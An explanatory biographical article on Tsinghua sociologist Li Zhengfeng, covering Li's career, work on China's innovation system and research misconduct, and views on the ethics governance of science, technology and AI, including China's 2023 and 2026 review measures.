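# Li Zhengfeng: career and work of a Tsinghua scholar of science, technology and society

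## Who is Li Zhengfeng, and what posts has Li held?

Li Zhengfeng (李正风) is a professor in the Department of Sociology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Li works on the social study of science, China's research strategy and policy, and the ethics of science and technology. Li also studies China's innovation system, the network of firms, universities, agencies and rules through which the country produces, spreads and uses new knowledge. Li has advised the Chinese state on a fifteen-year national research programme and on a revision of the law on scientific and technological progress.

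Tsinghua University's *Li Zhengfeng*, an undated profile in English, lists two posts besides the professorship. Li directs the Tsinghua University-CASAD Research Center for Synergetic-development of Science and Society and is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for Science & Technology Development and Governance. CASAD stands for the Academic Divisions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is made up of the academy's elected members and advises the state. The professorship looks current, since the department's Chinese staff list, 清华大学's *师资力量*, includes Li among the serving professors and lists retired staff separately.

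### STS and the sociology of science

Science, technology and society, or STS, is the study of how science and technology shape society and how society shapes them. *What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, dates the field's roots to the interwar years and the start of the Cold War, when historians and sociologists of science, and some scientists, were taking an interest in how scientific knowledge and technological systems relate to society. The best-known result was Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which helped scholars see scientific facts as products of investigations that depend on social conditions. The sociology of science is a narrower field that treats scientists, their institutions and their ways of producing knowledge as social facts, which can be studied with the same methods sociologists use for a village or a firm.

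In China, STS grew out of the "dialectics of nature", a branch of Marxist philosophy that goes back to Friedrich Engels's book of that name. Chinese universities taught it to graduate students in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine to train them in the philosophy of their subjects. In *当代中国 STS 理论进路及自主构建范式研究*, a paper on STS theory in contemporary China, Zhang and Yao trace how STS began as one topic within that philosophy and later became a sub-discipline of the history of science and technology. They find that philosophical, sociological and historical styles of STS coexist in China today. Li's own career has moved from philosophy to sociology.

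### From Qinghai to Tsinghua

The only source for Li's education and early career is *Zhengfeng Li*, an English CV on the website of Asia Growth Partners, an aggregator. Tsinghua's profile has no dates for either, so the details below are probable at best.

According to this CV, Li earned a Bachelor of Science at the University of Science and Technology of China, studying from September 1980 to July 1985, and then a Master of Philosophy at the same university. The CV dates the master's degree from September 1988 to July 1988, which is impossible. The start date is more likely to be the mistake, because Li's first job also begins in July 1988, but no Chinese original of the CV has been found that would give the correct date. The CV gives no subject for either degree and lists no doctorate. The missing doctorate is weak evidence that Li never earned one, since a copy with one clear error may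 well have gaps too, and Tsinghua University's profile leaves out education altogether.

From July 1988 to August 1997 Li taught at the Qinghai Provincial Party School, in China's northwest. Party schools train officials of the Chinese Communist Party. Li rose there from lecturer to associate professor and sat on the school's academic committee. The administrative posts show a change of subject along the way. Li was deputy director of the office for teaching and research in philosophy, then held the same rank in the office for modern science and technology, and finally ran that office. (The CV has no separate dates for these posts, so the sequence is simply the order in which Asia Growth Partners prints them.)

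Li moved to Tsinghua in September 1997 as an associate professor in the Institute of Science, Technology and Society, which then belonged to the School of Humanities and Social Sciences. From February to October 2001, Li was also deputy director of the propaganda department of the university's Party Committee. Li became a professor in 2002 and deputy director of the Institute in 2003.

The CV lists that last post as running "to present", but its latest dated entry is from 2006 and the Institute no longer exists, so it is unknown when Li stopped being deputy director.

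### The end of the Institute

The Institute began in 1978 as a division for teaching and research in dialectics of nature, and became an institute in 1985. Hong Wei, a sociologist who worked there and later made the same move as Li, describes it in *Keep Disseminating and Robust* as the first of its kind in China. Tsinghua closed it in the summer of 2018, almost three years before Hong wrote this history.

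Hong traces the closure to two policy changes. In 2011 dialectics of nature, until then required for all master's students, became optional and was cut from 48 hours to 18. The old course had needed at least 12 teachers at Tsinghua, and 16 at the peak, so the change removed much of the reason for a separate institute. From 2016, the state distributed resources for teaching and research by the ranking of each discipline instead of the ranking of the whole university. Many universities responded by closing weak or interdisciplinary units to strengthen their best departments. STS was not a discipline approved by the Ministry of Education, so splitting up the Institute and sending its staff to approved disciplines became, in Hong's words, "the rational choice".

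This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Yao's account, in which STS has an official place under the history of science and technology. The two accounts may describe different years. In any case, Li went to sociology, where STS has no official place in either account.

Two of the Institute's staff had left for the School of Marxism before the Institute ended. The other thirteen could choose where to go, and eight chose the new Department of the History of Science. Li was one of four who went to the Department of Sociology, along with Zhang Chenggang, Gao Lianghua and Hong. The remaining one went to the Institute of Economics.

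Hong's CV, 清华大学's *洪伟*, lists a post at the Institute until July 2018 and one in the Department from August 2018. Li transferred as part of the same reorganisation, probably also in August 2018, though no source gives a date for Li's transfer.

The Department is older than the Institute. According to Tsinghua University's *Department of Sociology*, it opened in 1926, closed in 1952 when the government reorganised university disciplines, and formally returned only in 2000. Tsinghua therefore had no sociology department when Li arrived in 1997. Before the 2018 move, the Institute had worked with the Department since 2014 to offer master's degrees and doctorates in sociology. It had also added sociology courses and pushed its students towards empirical research. After the move, the group kept a concentration in STS within the sociology degree.

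Tsinghua also kept its Center of Science, Technology and Society, which Hong describes as a way to maintain "a virtual STS community" across the departments where the staff had moved. The centre predates the Institute's closure in 2018, since 曾 and 洪 (2017) gave it as their affiliation in *STS的发展图景及其展望*, an interview with the American STS scholar Michael Lynch. Tsinghua University's *Hong Wei* lists Hong as the centre's associate director. Li's profile lists no post at this centre, which is separate from the two that Li helps to run.

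Hong reports that during the Chinese New Year of 2021, Li spoke to a gathering of prominent sociologists from northern China about the history and prospects of STS, and called on them to recognise its significance.

### Advisory work

Li's largest known piece of advisory work was on China's medium- and long-term programme for science and technology, which set out the fields of research the state meant to build up from 2006 to 2020. Tsinghua University lists Li as a member of the drafting group. The CV lists an "Important Contribution Award" for the programme in 2004, which must have been for preparatory work. The two entries are consistent, though both may be based on Li's own account. Neither source includes the size of the group or the part of the text that Li worked on.

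Li also belonged to an expert group on revising the Science and Technology Progress Law. Tsinghua's profile mentions "the revision" without a year, so it could mean either of two. China's legislature adopted the law in July 1993 and amended it in December 2007 and December 2021, according to the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021). The CV has no entry about the law, but its dated entries stop in 2006, so the omission does little to show which revision Li worked on.

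How much weight the appointment should carry depends partly on which revision it was. The 2021 revision went much further and produced the current law. When the draft had its first reading that August, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China mulls law revision to advance innovation in science, technology* (2021) that it would add three chapters, including one on basic research. The finished law has chapters on basic research and regional innovation, as well as on applied research, company innovation, research institutions and scientific staff. If Li sat on the 2021 group, Li advised on rules that govern Chinese research today, whereas legislators have since reworked the text that the 2007 group advised on.

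The Tsinghua–CASAD centre ties Li to another source of advice to the government. CASAD is the society of elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which also has research institutes and a system of higher education. In its *History*, CASAD dates itself to 1 June 1955 and says it is the state's highest advisory body on science and technology. Its members advise on research plans, strategies for whole disciplines and major decisions about science and technology. CASAD also says its advice played an important role in creating China's national innovation system, on which Li had published books by 1999.

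Li directs the joint centre, whose name suggests that it studies how science and society develop together. Its opening date, staff size and output are unconfirmed. Directing a joint centre with CASAD does not make someone a member of the academy, and Tsinghua's profile does not list Li as one.

Li is deputy director of a centre sponsored jointly by Tsinghua and the China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella body for scientific societies. According to Tsinghua University's *Center for Science & Technology Development and Governance* (2024), the centre belongs to the School of Public Policy and Management and works with the schools of social sciences and life sciences. It does research, consults on strategy and trains people. Its subjects include the assessment of ethical risks, ethical frameworks for biology, digital technology and the environment, and public participation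 in decisions about science.

The centre's stated aims are to become a leading national think tank, to shape laws, policies and standards for managing research, and to advocate China's perspectives on global governance of science and technology. Tsinghua University's description does not include any specific law or standard that the centre has changed, or Li's duties as deputy director.

### Societies, journals and honours

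Tsinghua University's profile of Li lists only past offices in learned societies. Li was vice chairman of the Chinese Association of Development Strategy Studies and an executive member of both the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature and the Chinese Association for Science of Science and S&T Policy.

Li was also a founder and the first chair of the sociology of science sub-committee of the Chinese Sociological Association. The Tsinghua group started a regular panel on the subject at the association's annual meeting in 2013 and turned it into a formal committee in 2015, with Hong as chief secretary. The Tsinghua CV still lists Hong in that post. It is not clear when Li stepped down as chair.

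An undated profile lists Li as the current associate editor-in-chief of two journals, *Studies in Science of Science* and *Cultures of Science*. The first journal's page for 曾 and 洪's interview names three organisations at the top, including Tsinghua's STS centre and the association for science policy in which Li was an executive member.

Tsinghua's profile mentions two honours, a place in a Beijing talent scheme for social science theorists in 2001 and a place in a Ministry of Education talent scheme in 2009. The CV adds thirteen prize entries from 1989 to 2004. Seven are provincial prizes from Qinghai for work in philosophy and social science, which suggests that Li was well regarded there before leaving. The prizes with a national reach include a youth award in dialectics of nature in 1996 and a first prize for works in the same field in 2003. Two entries repeat another line word for word.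 They could be copying errors or separate prizes for different works, so the total is uncertain. Asia Growth Partners' copy of the CV is the only source for these thirteen entries.

### The new ethics society

One might expect Li, who is interested in ethics, to belong to the new national society for the field, the 中国科技伦理学会 (roughly, the China science and technology ethics society). It was founded on 27 November 2026 at Fudan University in Shanghai. The Xinhua reporters 温 and 樊 (2026), in *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*, trace it to a 2022 policy document in which the central offices of the Communist Party and the government called for such a society. Chinese scholars had long worked on the ethics of medicine, AI, engineering and research practice, but mostly in separate circles, and the society is meant to bring them together. Its secretariat is at Fudan, and its supervising body is the China Association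 for Science and Technology, which also co-sponsors the Tsinghua centre where Li is deputy director.

The society's first president is Mei Hong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a professor at Peking University. The society plans to study problems that come up in research practice and to advise on ethical norms, standards and laws (高, 2026, *中国科技伦理学会成立 梅宏院士担任首任理事长*). It held its first annual conference alongside the founding meeting. There, Jiang Xiaojuan of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued that the field has plenty of consensus but too little action, that technology changes faster than the rules, and that ethical principles come without concrete measures for applying them (刘, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*). Jiang wanted markets, civil society and citizens to share the work, with the government in charge of the most important prohibitions.

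None of these three reports mentions Li, but they do not print a full list of officers or members, so Li may still belong to the society or hold a lesser office in it. It is also unclear whether Li sits on the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, the government's top body for research ethics. Tsinghua University's profile of Li does not list a seat on it, but the profile is undated, so Li may have been appointed since it was written.

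## What has Li written about how science and innovation work?

Before working on ethics, Li mostly studied how countries produce and use knowledge. An early result was *Research on China's Innovation System* (1999), a book Li wrote with Zeng Guoping, a Tsinghua professor whom Hong lists as a past director of the university's STS institute. According to Asia Growth Partners, the book's subtitle is *Technology, Institution and Knowledge*. Li and Zeng explain these three terms in a 1999 article, *National Innovation System and Knowledge Economic*. They cite the book when they introduce the terms, so the article is probably a fair guide to the book's scheme. The citation confirms the book's main title and year, and gives the publisher as Shandong Education Press.

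### The three parts of an innovation system

Li and Zeng begin by reviewing earlier definitions of a national innovation system. The economist Christopher Freeman defined it as a network of public and private institutions whose activities and interactions start, import, modify and spread new technologies. Another economist, Bengt-Åke Lundvall, focused on knowledge instead of technology, defining the system as the elements and relationships within a country that interact to produce, spread and use new knowledge of economic value. Li and Zeng also review definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and conclude that all these definitions emphasise interaction. On this view, a country could have good laboratories and factories and still innovate badly if little knowledge passed between them.

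For Li and Zeng, better interaction means getting three kinds of innovation to work together:

- Technological innovation takes a new idea through to practical and successful use. Li and Zeng take this from R. Mueser, who reviewed more than 300 papers in the mid-1980s and found that about three quarters defined it in roughly this way.
- Institutional innovation produces better rules. An "institution" here is a set of rules that constrains people's social, political and economic behaviour, so a patent law counts and a university does not. (Freeman's "institutions" are organisations, which is a different sense of the word.)
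- Knowledge innovation adds to the knowledge that the other two need. Most of it comes from experimental research and development, but practical experience counts too, and so does a new understanding of an old finding.

Each kind supports the others. New knowledge gives engineers more to draw on, while new technology opens up subjects for research and helps pay for it. Rules give people reasons to develop either, but the rules cannot improve without new knowledge and technology.

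Li and Zeng nevertheless put technology at the centre, for two reasons. They judge an innovation system by whether it develops society's productive forces, strengthens the country and raises living standards, and they think research and new rules do this only through the technology they lead to. (These criteria closely follow those Deng Xiaoping set out in 1992 for judging economic reform.) They also argue that countries need innovation systems because they compete internationally, largely through their firms' technology.

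This commits Li and Zeng to less than it seems to, because they add that when a lack of knowledge or bad rules hold technology back, that problem should be solved first. They judge success by technology, which leaves open where a government should spend its money. The first of their two reasons is the weaker one, because some research raises living standards without leading to any new technology. For example, doctors may learn from a study that a common treatment does not work, and it is hard to see how Li and Zeng would count such research.

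### Knowledge flows and catching up

Governments had usually measured innovation by inputs, such as research spending and the number of researchers, and by outputs, such as patents. Li and Zeng accept that these figures are important but compare them to a static sample. The figures leave out the interaction between organisations, so they poorly explain trends in growth and productivity. Li and Zeng would rather measure how knowledge flows between people and organisations, so that governments can find bottlenecks and design policies to clear them.

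Li and Zeng call this approach fruitful, though not the only one. It was becoming more practical at the time because information technology made it easier to track knowledge recorded in publications and patents. But the OECD report they quote also stresses tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience, and a count of papers and patents would miss most of it. The article does not apply the method to Chinese data.

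They expected knowledge flows to matter more as economies came to depend on knowledge. They traced high-technology industry back to what the economic historian Douglass North called the second economic revolution, the joining of science and technology at the end of the 19th century. As these industries grew, production needed more knowledge, and a growing number of specialised organisations produced and spread it. A firm's success increasingly depended on gathering and using knowledge from these public, private and academic organisations.

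Li and Zeng warned that countries that missed this shift would become "trunk countries", which make physical goods using knowledge, technology and ideas supplied by the advanced economies, or "brain countries". The split has not been that clear, since China now leads the world in manufacturing and is also one of the largest producers of research.

They advised developing countries to industrialise faster while preparing for the knowledge economy. They argued that carefully chosen imitation would modernise traditional industries and build up skills and resources. To overtake the leaders, they recommended independent innovation (自主创新) for a limited number of strategic goals. That term became a slogan of the 2006–2020 research programme that Li helped to draft. It was already common in Chinese policy by then, so this is little evidence that the idea came from Li.

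Much of this thinking came from abroad, and Li helped bring it into Chinese. Asia Growth Partners lists two translations of US government reports from 1999. Li translated *Technology and National Interest*, from the National Science and Technology Council, alone and *Changing Science and Technology in the 21st Century*, from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, with Gao Lianghua and others. Li and Zeng also edited a volume on innovation systems in various countries (1999) and another on those in the European Union (2001).

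### How scientific knowledge is produced

The same CV lists Li's 2006 book as *The Mode of Production and Evolution of Scientific Knowledge*. The Chinese title, 科学知识生产方式及其演变, shows more clearly that "evolution" refers to the mode of production. The CV does not summarize the book and no review has been found, so it is unclear what stages Li distinguishes, what drives the change from one to the next and which historical cases Li uses.

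A Chinese scholar of science in 2006 could have understood "mode of production" in at least two ways. In Marxism, it means the way a society makes its goods, including the tools and skills people use and the relations between owners and workers. Li had helped to run the philosophy office of a party school and would have known this sense well. The phrase could also have referred to a debate among scholars elsewhere about whether science had gone through an "epochal break", from academic research done out of curiosity and to serve the public to "postacademic" research closer to corporate interests. The 1999 article describes how many kinds of organisation came to produce knowledge, which is nearer to this second sense. But the article is seven years older than the book, and Li may have held a different view by 2006.

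Little is also known about *Philosophical Reflections on Cyberspace* (2001). The CV entry credits it to Zeng, Li, Duan Weiwen, Huang Peijian and Sun Xijie but does not show which parts Li wrote.

### What kind of field is STS?

In 2006 Li also edited *Towards Science and Technology Studies*. It came out just after a long argument among Chinese scholars over what to call STS and where to put it. *Translating STS in China* (Santos, Sharif and Xing, 2023) describes this argument as most intense from 2000 to 2005. Zeng, a leading voice in it, wanted to name the field 科学技术学, literally "science and technology studies", and make it an independent discipline modelled on Cornell University's department, with Chinese Marxism as one of its foundations. Official status would have made it easier for STS scholars to set up training programmes and compete for grants in their own field.

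Others disliked the plan. Wu Guosheng of Peking University and Liu Dun of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thought STS should stay an open platform for many disciplines. Guo Guichun of Shanxi University and colleagues saw the proposal as a way for philosophers such as Zeng to use the STS label to protect their own discipline's status. The two sides never agreed, and as of 2022 STS was still not an independent discipline in China.

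The title of Li's volume closely resembles that of an article Zeng published in 2003, "On heading towards *Kexue Jishu Xue*" (the last three words are Zeng's name for the field). Li therefore probably sided with Zeng, but a title is weak evidence, and an editor can include views from both sides.

Twelve years later, Li returned to the subject with Lu Xiao in *Reflections on STS in Mainland China* (Li and Lu, 2018), which examines how Chinese society shaped the field. They find that Marxism, especially dialectics of nature, profoundly affected what Chinese STS scholars knew, who they were and how they built their discipline. Western sociology of science arrived after 1978, and its relationship with Marxism has kept changing since. China's reforms gave STS scholars new problems to study and a chance to do participatory research.

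In their own history, Santos and colleagues cite this article on the Marxist reformers of the late 1970s, whose slogan of "emancipating the mind, seeking truth from facts" made dialectics of nature less dogmatic. They also cite it, along with two other works, for the view that the discipline's scholars turned to STS partly because their field had been too centred on China. Li was writing about a movement in which Li's own colleagues were prominent. IsisCB, a bibliography for the history of science, dates the article to June 2018, the summer Li's institute closed.

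### Fake peer reviews

A second paper in the same journal issue, written with Han Junhui, then a doctoral student at the institute, is the most concrete of Li's works on the sociology of science. *How Metrics-Based Academic Evaluation Could Systematically Induce Academic Misconduct* (Han and Li, 2018) examines a 2015 scandal in which the publisher BioMed Central retracted a batch of articles because someone had faked their peer reviews. Han and Li wanted to know who had faked the reviews and why.

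The China Association for Science and Technology invited Han and Li to join its investigation of the case. Han and Li carried out several interviews, including one with a clinician at a military hospital in Jinan and one with an author at Ludong University, and the association gave them its reports on all the interviews. The case covers 41 articles. BioMed Central first gave fake peer review as the reason for retracting all of them, and later corrected the notice for one.

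Han and Li found that commercial agencies offering to help people publish had made up the reviews. The agencies' clients included clinicians who needed publications to qualify for a higher professional title. Hospitals had different requirements for these titles, but all put great weight on publishing.

Han and Li build on the work of Mario Biagioli, an STS scholar who thinks academic culture is moving from "publish or perish" to "impact or perish". When a good score becomes the goal, some people commit what he calls postproduction misconduct. Instead of inventing data, they tamper with how others review or count the research after it is finished. Han and Li add that in this case the agencies, not the authors, forged the reviews, and they attribute the fraud more to the system for awarding titles than to individual authors. That system is an institution in the sense used in the 1999 article,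 a set of rules that gives people incentives. Li and Zeng mainly discussed rules that encourage innovation, but such rules can also encourage fraud, as they did here.

The causal claim is hard to establish from one scandal. Many other clinicians faced the same rules and presumably never paid for a fake review, and without comparing the two groups it is unclear how much the rules explain. The interviewees also had good reason to blame the system when they spoke to an official inquiry. Han and Li use a cautious "could" in their title but not in their abstract, and the title is closer to what a single case can support.

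### Journals and open science

Li's interest in how knowledge moves between organisations continues in a recent paper with Li Fu of Shenzhen University. Li and Li (2024), in *Path of knowledge transformation in scientific journals*, ask what journals should do under open science, the movement to make research freely available for others to read and reuse. Through text analysis, case studies and logical argument, they compare the ways in which traditional journals help to turn knowledge into practical use with the ways open to journals now. (The paper gives Li's affiliation as Tsinghua's STS centre.)

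Li and Li think journals take an active part in producing knowledge and connect the other participants. They propose separate routes for getting knowledge to researchers, academic institutions, governments and the public, and want journals to develop in integrated clusters. They conclude that such changes can make the use of knowledge more efficient and improve its quality. None of their methods measures efficiency or quality, so this remains an untested proposal.

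## What does Li argue about the ethics of science and technology, including AI?

Li sets out these views for a general audience in a China News Service interview, *Without ethics, will technology backfire on humanity?* Tsinghua's English copy has no date, but Li discusses a policy document from March 2022 and the interviewer treats it as news, so the interview probably took place soon afterward.

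Li says technology "backfires" when something people do or make ends up harming them. Li thinks biotechnology and AI could both backfire, and that the harm could become global or escape human control as technology grows more powerful. Li does not estimate how likely this is or explain how it would happen, so the interview is better evidence of Li's concerns than of the danger itself.

Li thinks China has to act quickly because it started late. Britain and Germany became scientific powers when scientists mostly studied mechanical motion and inorganic matter. By 2016, when China set itself the goal of becoming one, much more research concerned human beings, and ethical problems came up at almost every step. Western countries also had decades to develop their systems from the bottom up, beginning with ethics committees in the 1960s. In an ethics review, a committee assesses a project's ethical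 risks and can approve the project, require changes or refuse it.

Li claims only that ethical problems in science and technology were less concentrated in the past, which is plausible, though the historical contrast is a little too neat. In the 1890s the German doctor Albert Neisser injected women with serum from syphilis patients without their consent, and Prussia issued rules on medical experiments in 1900.

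Internationally, Li worries most about ethics dumping, in which researchers take work that a country with strict rules would refuse and do it in a country with weaker ones. Li wants international standards and conventions to prevent this, but also thinks that the best way to govern research in one country may not be the best in another.

Li says governance should steer research without hindering it. A committee that refuses a project does hinder that project, but the claim is easier to defend for science as a whole, since one scandal can set a field back more than years of review would.

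### The 2022 Opinions and the rules for review

The document Li discusses, the Opinions on Strengthening Governance over Ethics in Science and Technology, is the one that called for a national ethics society. China News Service describes it as China's first national guidance on the subject. "Science and technology ethics governance" (科技伦理治理) is the Chinese policy term for the norms, committees, laws and education meant to keep research and technology within ethical limits. In the newspaper commentary *以中华智慧引领科技向善*, 侯 and 易 (2026) explain that the Opinions cover ethical principles, the division of responsibilities, institutional support, and review and supervision. The Opinions put human well-being first among the principles and assign responsibilities to the government, research institutions, scientific societies and individual researchers.

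Li prefers a broader definition of the ethics of science and technology than the one in the Opinions, which covers values and norms for activities such as research and development. Wang Shuo, Wen Kanxiao and Li (2024), in *中国式现代化视域下科技伦理治理的问题意识*, call this the narrow sense, close to research ethics and academic integrity. They mostly use a broad sense, which is the social ethics of an age that science and technology have transformed. In this sense, anyone, including non-scientists, can cause an ethical problem or help to govern one.

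The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies (2023) turned the Opinions into a procedure with *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, trial measures that took effect that December. Organisations that do ethically sensitive work in fields such as life science, medicine and AI must set up a committee of at least seven people, including experts in ethics and law and someone from outside the organisation. Two thirds of the members at a meeting must agree to a decision, normally within 30 days. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of seven kinds of project, including basic research that alters the genes of human embryos and clinical studies of brain implants for treating mental illness.

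### Why Li thinks the new problems are different

Li and Liu Yaoyao (2024) give a fuller argument in *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点*, a four-page opinion piece in the *Chinese Science Bulletin* that presents no original data. They describe what current technology does, then discuss the ethical problems it causes and propose four remedies.

They think digital technology, AI and the life sciences disrupt human life at three levels. Machines now replace some mental work as well as the physical work they replaced earlier, which challenges humans' special position as the ones who think and decide. People can now alter their own bodies, for example through gene editing, as well as control nature outside themselves. Technology has also become part of the structure of society, as in smart cities, so its designers' preferences and the unequal distribution of its benefits become part of that structure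 too.

From this they derive six features of the new ethical problems:

- **Earlier onset.** Problems now arise during basic research and early development. For example, neural networks are opaque and unpredictable, so tests designed for systems with fixed behaviour may no longer work.
- **Wide spread.** The same technology affects individuals, organisations, countries and humanity as a whole, and causes trouble in many industries at once.
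- **Deep disruption.** Enhancing human beings could undermine moral ideas that rest on a shared human nature.
- **Greater uncertainty.** Technologies develop quickly and speed each other up, so nobody can reliably predict the harm, and existing ethical frameworks may not cover it.
- **More specialised knowledge.** Risks differ so much between technologies that people with limited information struggle to write accurate, uniform principles.
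- **Dependence on setting.** What counts as acceptable varies with culture and use. Li and Liu mention national differences in limits on data use, and resistance to IVF and stem-cell treatment among the public in Muslim countries.

Li and Liu do not compare these problems with those of earlier technologies, so they have not shown that all six features are new. At least one of the features, earlier onset, has a clear precedent. Recombinant DNA was still in basic research when leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safeguards.

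### Facial recognition

In the interview, Li asks how people can use facial recognition without compromising the public's privacy, but does not answer the question. Li and Liu do not discuss facial recognition, so the following application of their six features is not Li's.

The first problem can arise in training, if developers use photographs of people who never agreed to it. The technology then spreads to phones, shops, offices and police work. Its effects are uncertain, partly because a company could collect images of faces to open doors and later use them to track its staff. Judging a system also takes specialised knowledge, for example to check whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than others.

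The idea of deep disruption fits facial recognition less well. Facial recognition may end anonymity in public places, which is a large social change, but it does not alter human nature in the way Li and Liu fear gene editing could.

The explanation that fits best is that people's acceptance of facial recognition depends on the setting, and there is some evidence for this. Wang, Wen and Li report a December 2023 survey in which Tsinghua's STS centre asked about different uses of the technology and found that acceptance varied greatly between them. The survey had 3,000 valid responses from an online sample with quotas for region and age. Because the sample was not random, the exact percentages may be off, but that is unlikely to explain large differences between the same people's answers. They also cite a separate 2021 survey in which about 82% of Chinese respondents accepted a surveillance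 network that uses facial recognition. Yet facial recognition was also one of the two technologies that the public viewed most negatively.

Li says in the interview that growing public awareness of ethics gives society a realistic basis for consensus on questions like this one. These results complicate that hope, because people who are well aware of the risks can still disagree if some care more about privacy and others about safety.

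### The four remedies, and two tensions

Li and Liu recommend combining agile governance, which revises rules quickly as a technology and its risks become better known, with preventive governance, which deals with problems before they happen. They also recommend strengthening ethics review, with committees that balance experts from the sciences and the humanities. Finally, they want more support for ethics research, including social experiments, and more ethics education for students and the public, who should take part in governance.

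The second remedy seems to conflict with Li and Liu's own analysis. They say that accurate, uniform principles are hard to achieve and that problems depend on the local setting, yet they want review committees to help frame universal principles suited to both China and the world.

The best way to reconcile the two is to separate broad values from detailed rules. Almost everyone can agree that privacy matters but still disagree about whether a school may scan its pupils' faces. A committee with varied expertise could work out what privacy requires in that school, and its decisions could gradually improve the general principle. Li's other work supports this reading. Wang, Wen and Li write that countries understand ethical problems differently but share some unchanging basic values. However, a committee in one hospital or company sees only its own projects, so it is badly placed to write principles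 for the world. It could instead supply cases to a national or international body that writes them.

The first remedy is also in tension with itself, because prevention requires foresight and Li and Liu think the new problems are very hard to foresee. Quick revision can make up for poor foresight when the harm is reversible, as when a regulator tells a shop to switch off its cameras, but it helps much less after a scientist has made a genetic change that children will inherit. Li and Liu do not explain when prevention should take priority, but reversibility would be a sensible test.

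### Ethics and "Chinese modernisation"

Wang, Wen and Li start from the five features of "Chinese modernisation" that the Communist Party's 20th congress listed in 2022, and derive ethical questions from each.

The first feature is a huge population, and here they ask how China can raise ethical literacy, balance many different views and limit how far harm spreads. Under common prosperity, they ask how to stop algorithms from exploiting workers, such as food-delivery riders, and widening the gap between rich and poor. They draw on Marxism and Chinese tradition to discuss questions about values under the balance of material and spiritual civilisation. Under harmony with nature, they discuss both the damage technology does to the environment and its use in monitoring pollution. Peaceful development covers what China should learn from other countries, ethics dumping and global rules.

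Many of these questions also arise in other countries, since algorithms manage delivery riders there too. The point about population is more specific to China. Wang, Wen and Li describe how the Royal Free hospital in London gave DeepMind the data of 1.6 million patients without informed consent, and argue that similar failures in China could do harm on a far larger scale. They also use this case to argue that political and commercial interests often distort Western governance. But they mention Chinese disputes over apps that collected personal data illegally and over facial recognition without drawing a similar conclusion about China.

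Wang, Wen and Li use the Tsinghua survey again. About 40% of respondents worried that technology would cause unemployment, and the same share thought it might increase inequality. They conclude that the public is rather worried about inequality, though fewer than half of respondents expressed each concern.

Their treatment of ethics dumping is more nationalistic than Li's in the interview, where Li asked countries to abandon "parochial national protectionism and nationalism" and build trust. They present ethics dumping as a matter of national self-reliance and say China must stop foreign forces from exploiting gaps in its regulation. The two positions are compatible, since stricter review in China would protect Chinese patients and leave fewer places for researchers to take dubious work.

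Their evidence that dumping is widespread is mixed. They list real abuses, including genetic research on the San people of southern Africa and the collection of blood samples from villagers in Anhui. They also list He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, but their definition requires researchers from one country to work in another, and He was a Chinese scientist working in China. They may count the case because he had an American collaborator. They add that 64% of a set of registered clinical studies took place only outside the United States, but this is weak evidence of dumping because most rich countries are also outside the United States.

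The ministry's 2023 measures require an international project that needs ethics review to pass the review required in every partner's country, so foreign researchers cannot take the common route of relying on Chinese approval alone. The rule is weaker if a researcher leaves their home institution out of the project, because the home country may then have no partner whose work it can review.

### Do principles help in practice?

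Wang Shuo (2026), in *科技伦理研究的身份困境分析*, argues that Chinese research on the ethics of science and technology is mostly normative, focusing on what people ought to do, and so gives too little practical guidance. Organisations around the world issued more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and recommendations between 2016 and 2022, but few concrete measures followed. Wang wants more surveys, case studies, analysis of social media and simulated experiments.

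Such methods can produce findings that philosophers might not expect. Wang cites an analysis of online comments about the gene-edited babies. Officials and elites condemned He, but some members of the public thought it mattered more for China to get ahead in technology than to follow international ethical standards.

Liu reports that Jiang made a similar complaint at the new ethics society's first conference, saying that there was a lack of specific standards for measuring whether anyone meets a principle. The two criticisms are not fully independent, since Wang cites a 2025 article by Jiang on the slow progress from AI principles to practice.

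Neither critic names Li, and Wang cites Li and Liu approvingly, but the criticism fits Li and Liu's article fairly well. They want rules that change quickly but do not say what should trigger a change, and they want better committees but do not say how to judge one. The criticism fits Li's wider work less well, because Li and Liu themselves call for social experiments, Li's other 2024 paper uses a survey, and Li co-wrote an empirical study of ethics courses at 17 universities that year.

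Wang also opposes making the field a separate discipline, and cites Zeng's failed campaign to do this for STS as a warning. STS scholars have since gained some recognition without having a separate discipline. In March 2025, China's National Social Science Fund added STS as a top-level category for grant applications, with the ethics of science and technology as a major topic.

### The 2026 rules for AI

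China now has AI ethics rules that are much more specific than Li's proposals. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies (2026) issued trial measures, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*, dated 20 March. The ministry announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes a system with three tiers: committees inside organisations, outside service centres, and expert review that the government organises for high-risk projects. Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, control and reliability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. A project that needs changes has to come back for another review. (The English translation by Geopolitechs has "approval after modification" here, which is more lenient than the Chinese.)

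All four of Li and Liu's remedies have some counterpart in the measures:

| Remedy | Closest provisions in the 2026 measures | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agile and preventive governance | Applicants assess risks and plan for emergencies in advance. Reviewers generally check approved projects at least every 12 months, or every six for high-risk ones. Ministries can update the high-risk list. | The measures set deadlines and intervals. Li and Liu set none. |
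| Stronger ethics review | Committees include experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. Service centres help organisations that cannot do their own reviews. | Committees judge projects and have no stated role in framing universal principles. |
| More ethics research | The state supports review tools, open datasets and risk tests for particular uses. | The emphasis is on technical tools, with no mention of social experiments. |
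| Education and public participation | The state promotes public education, courses and professional training. | The measures encourage public participation but reserve no committee seats for the public. |

The measures also require reviewers to ask whether developers have taken steps to prevent algorithms from exploiting people, a concern Wang, Wen and Li share.

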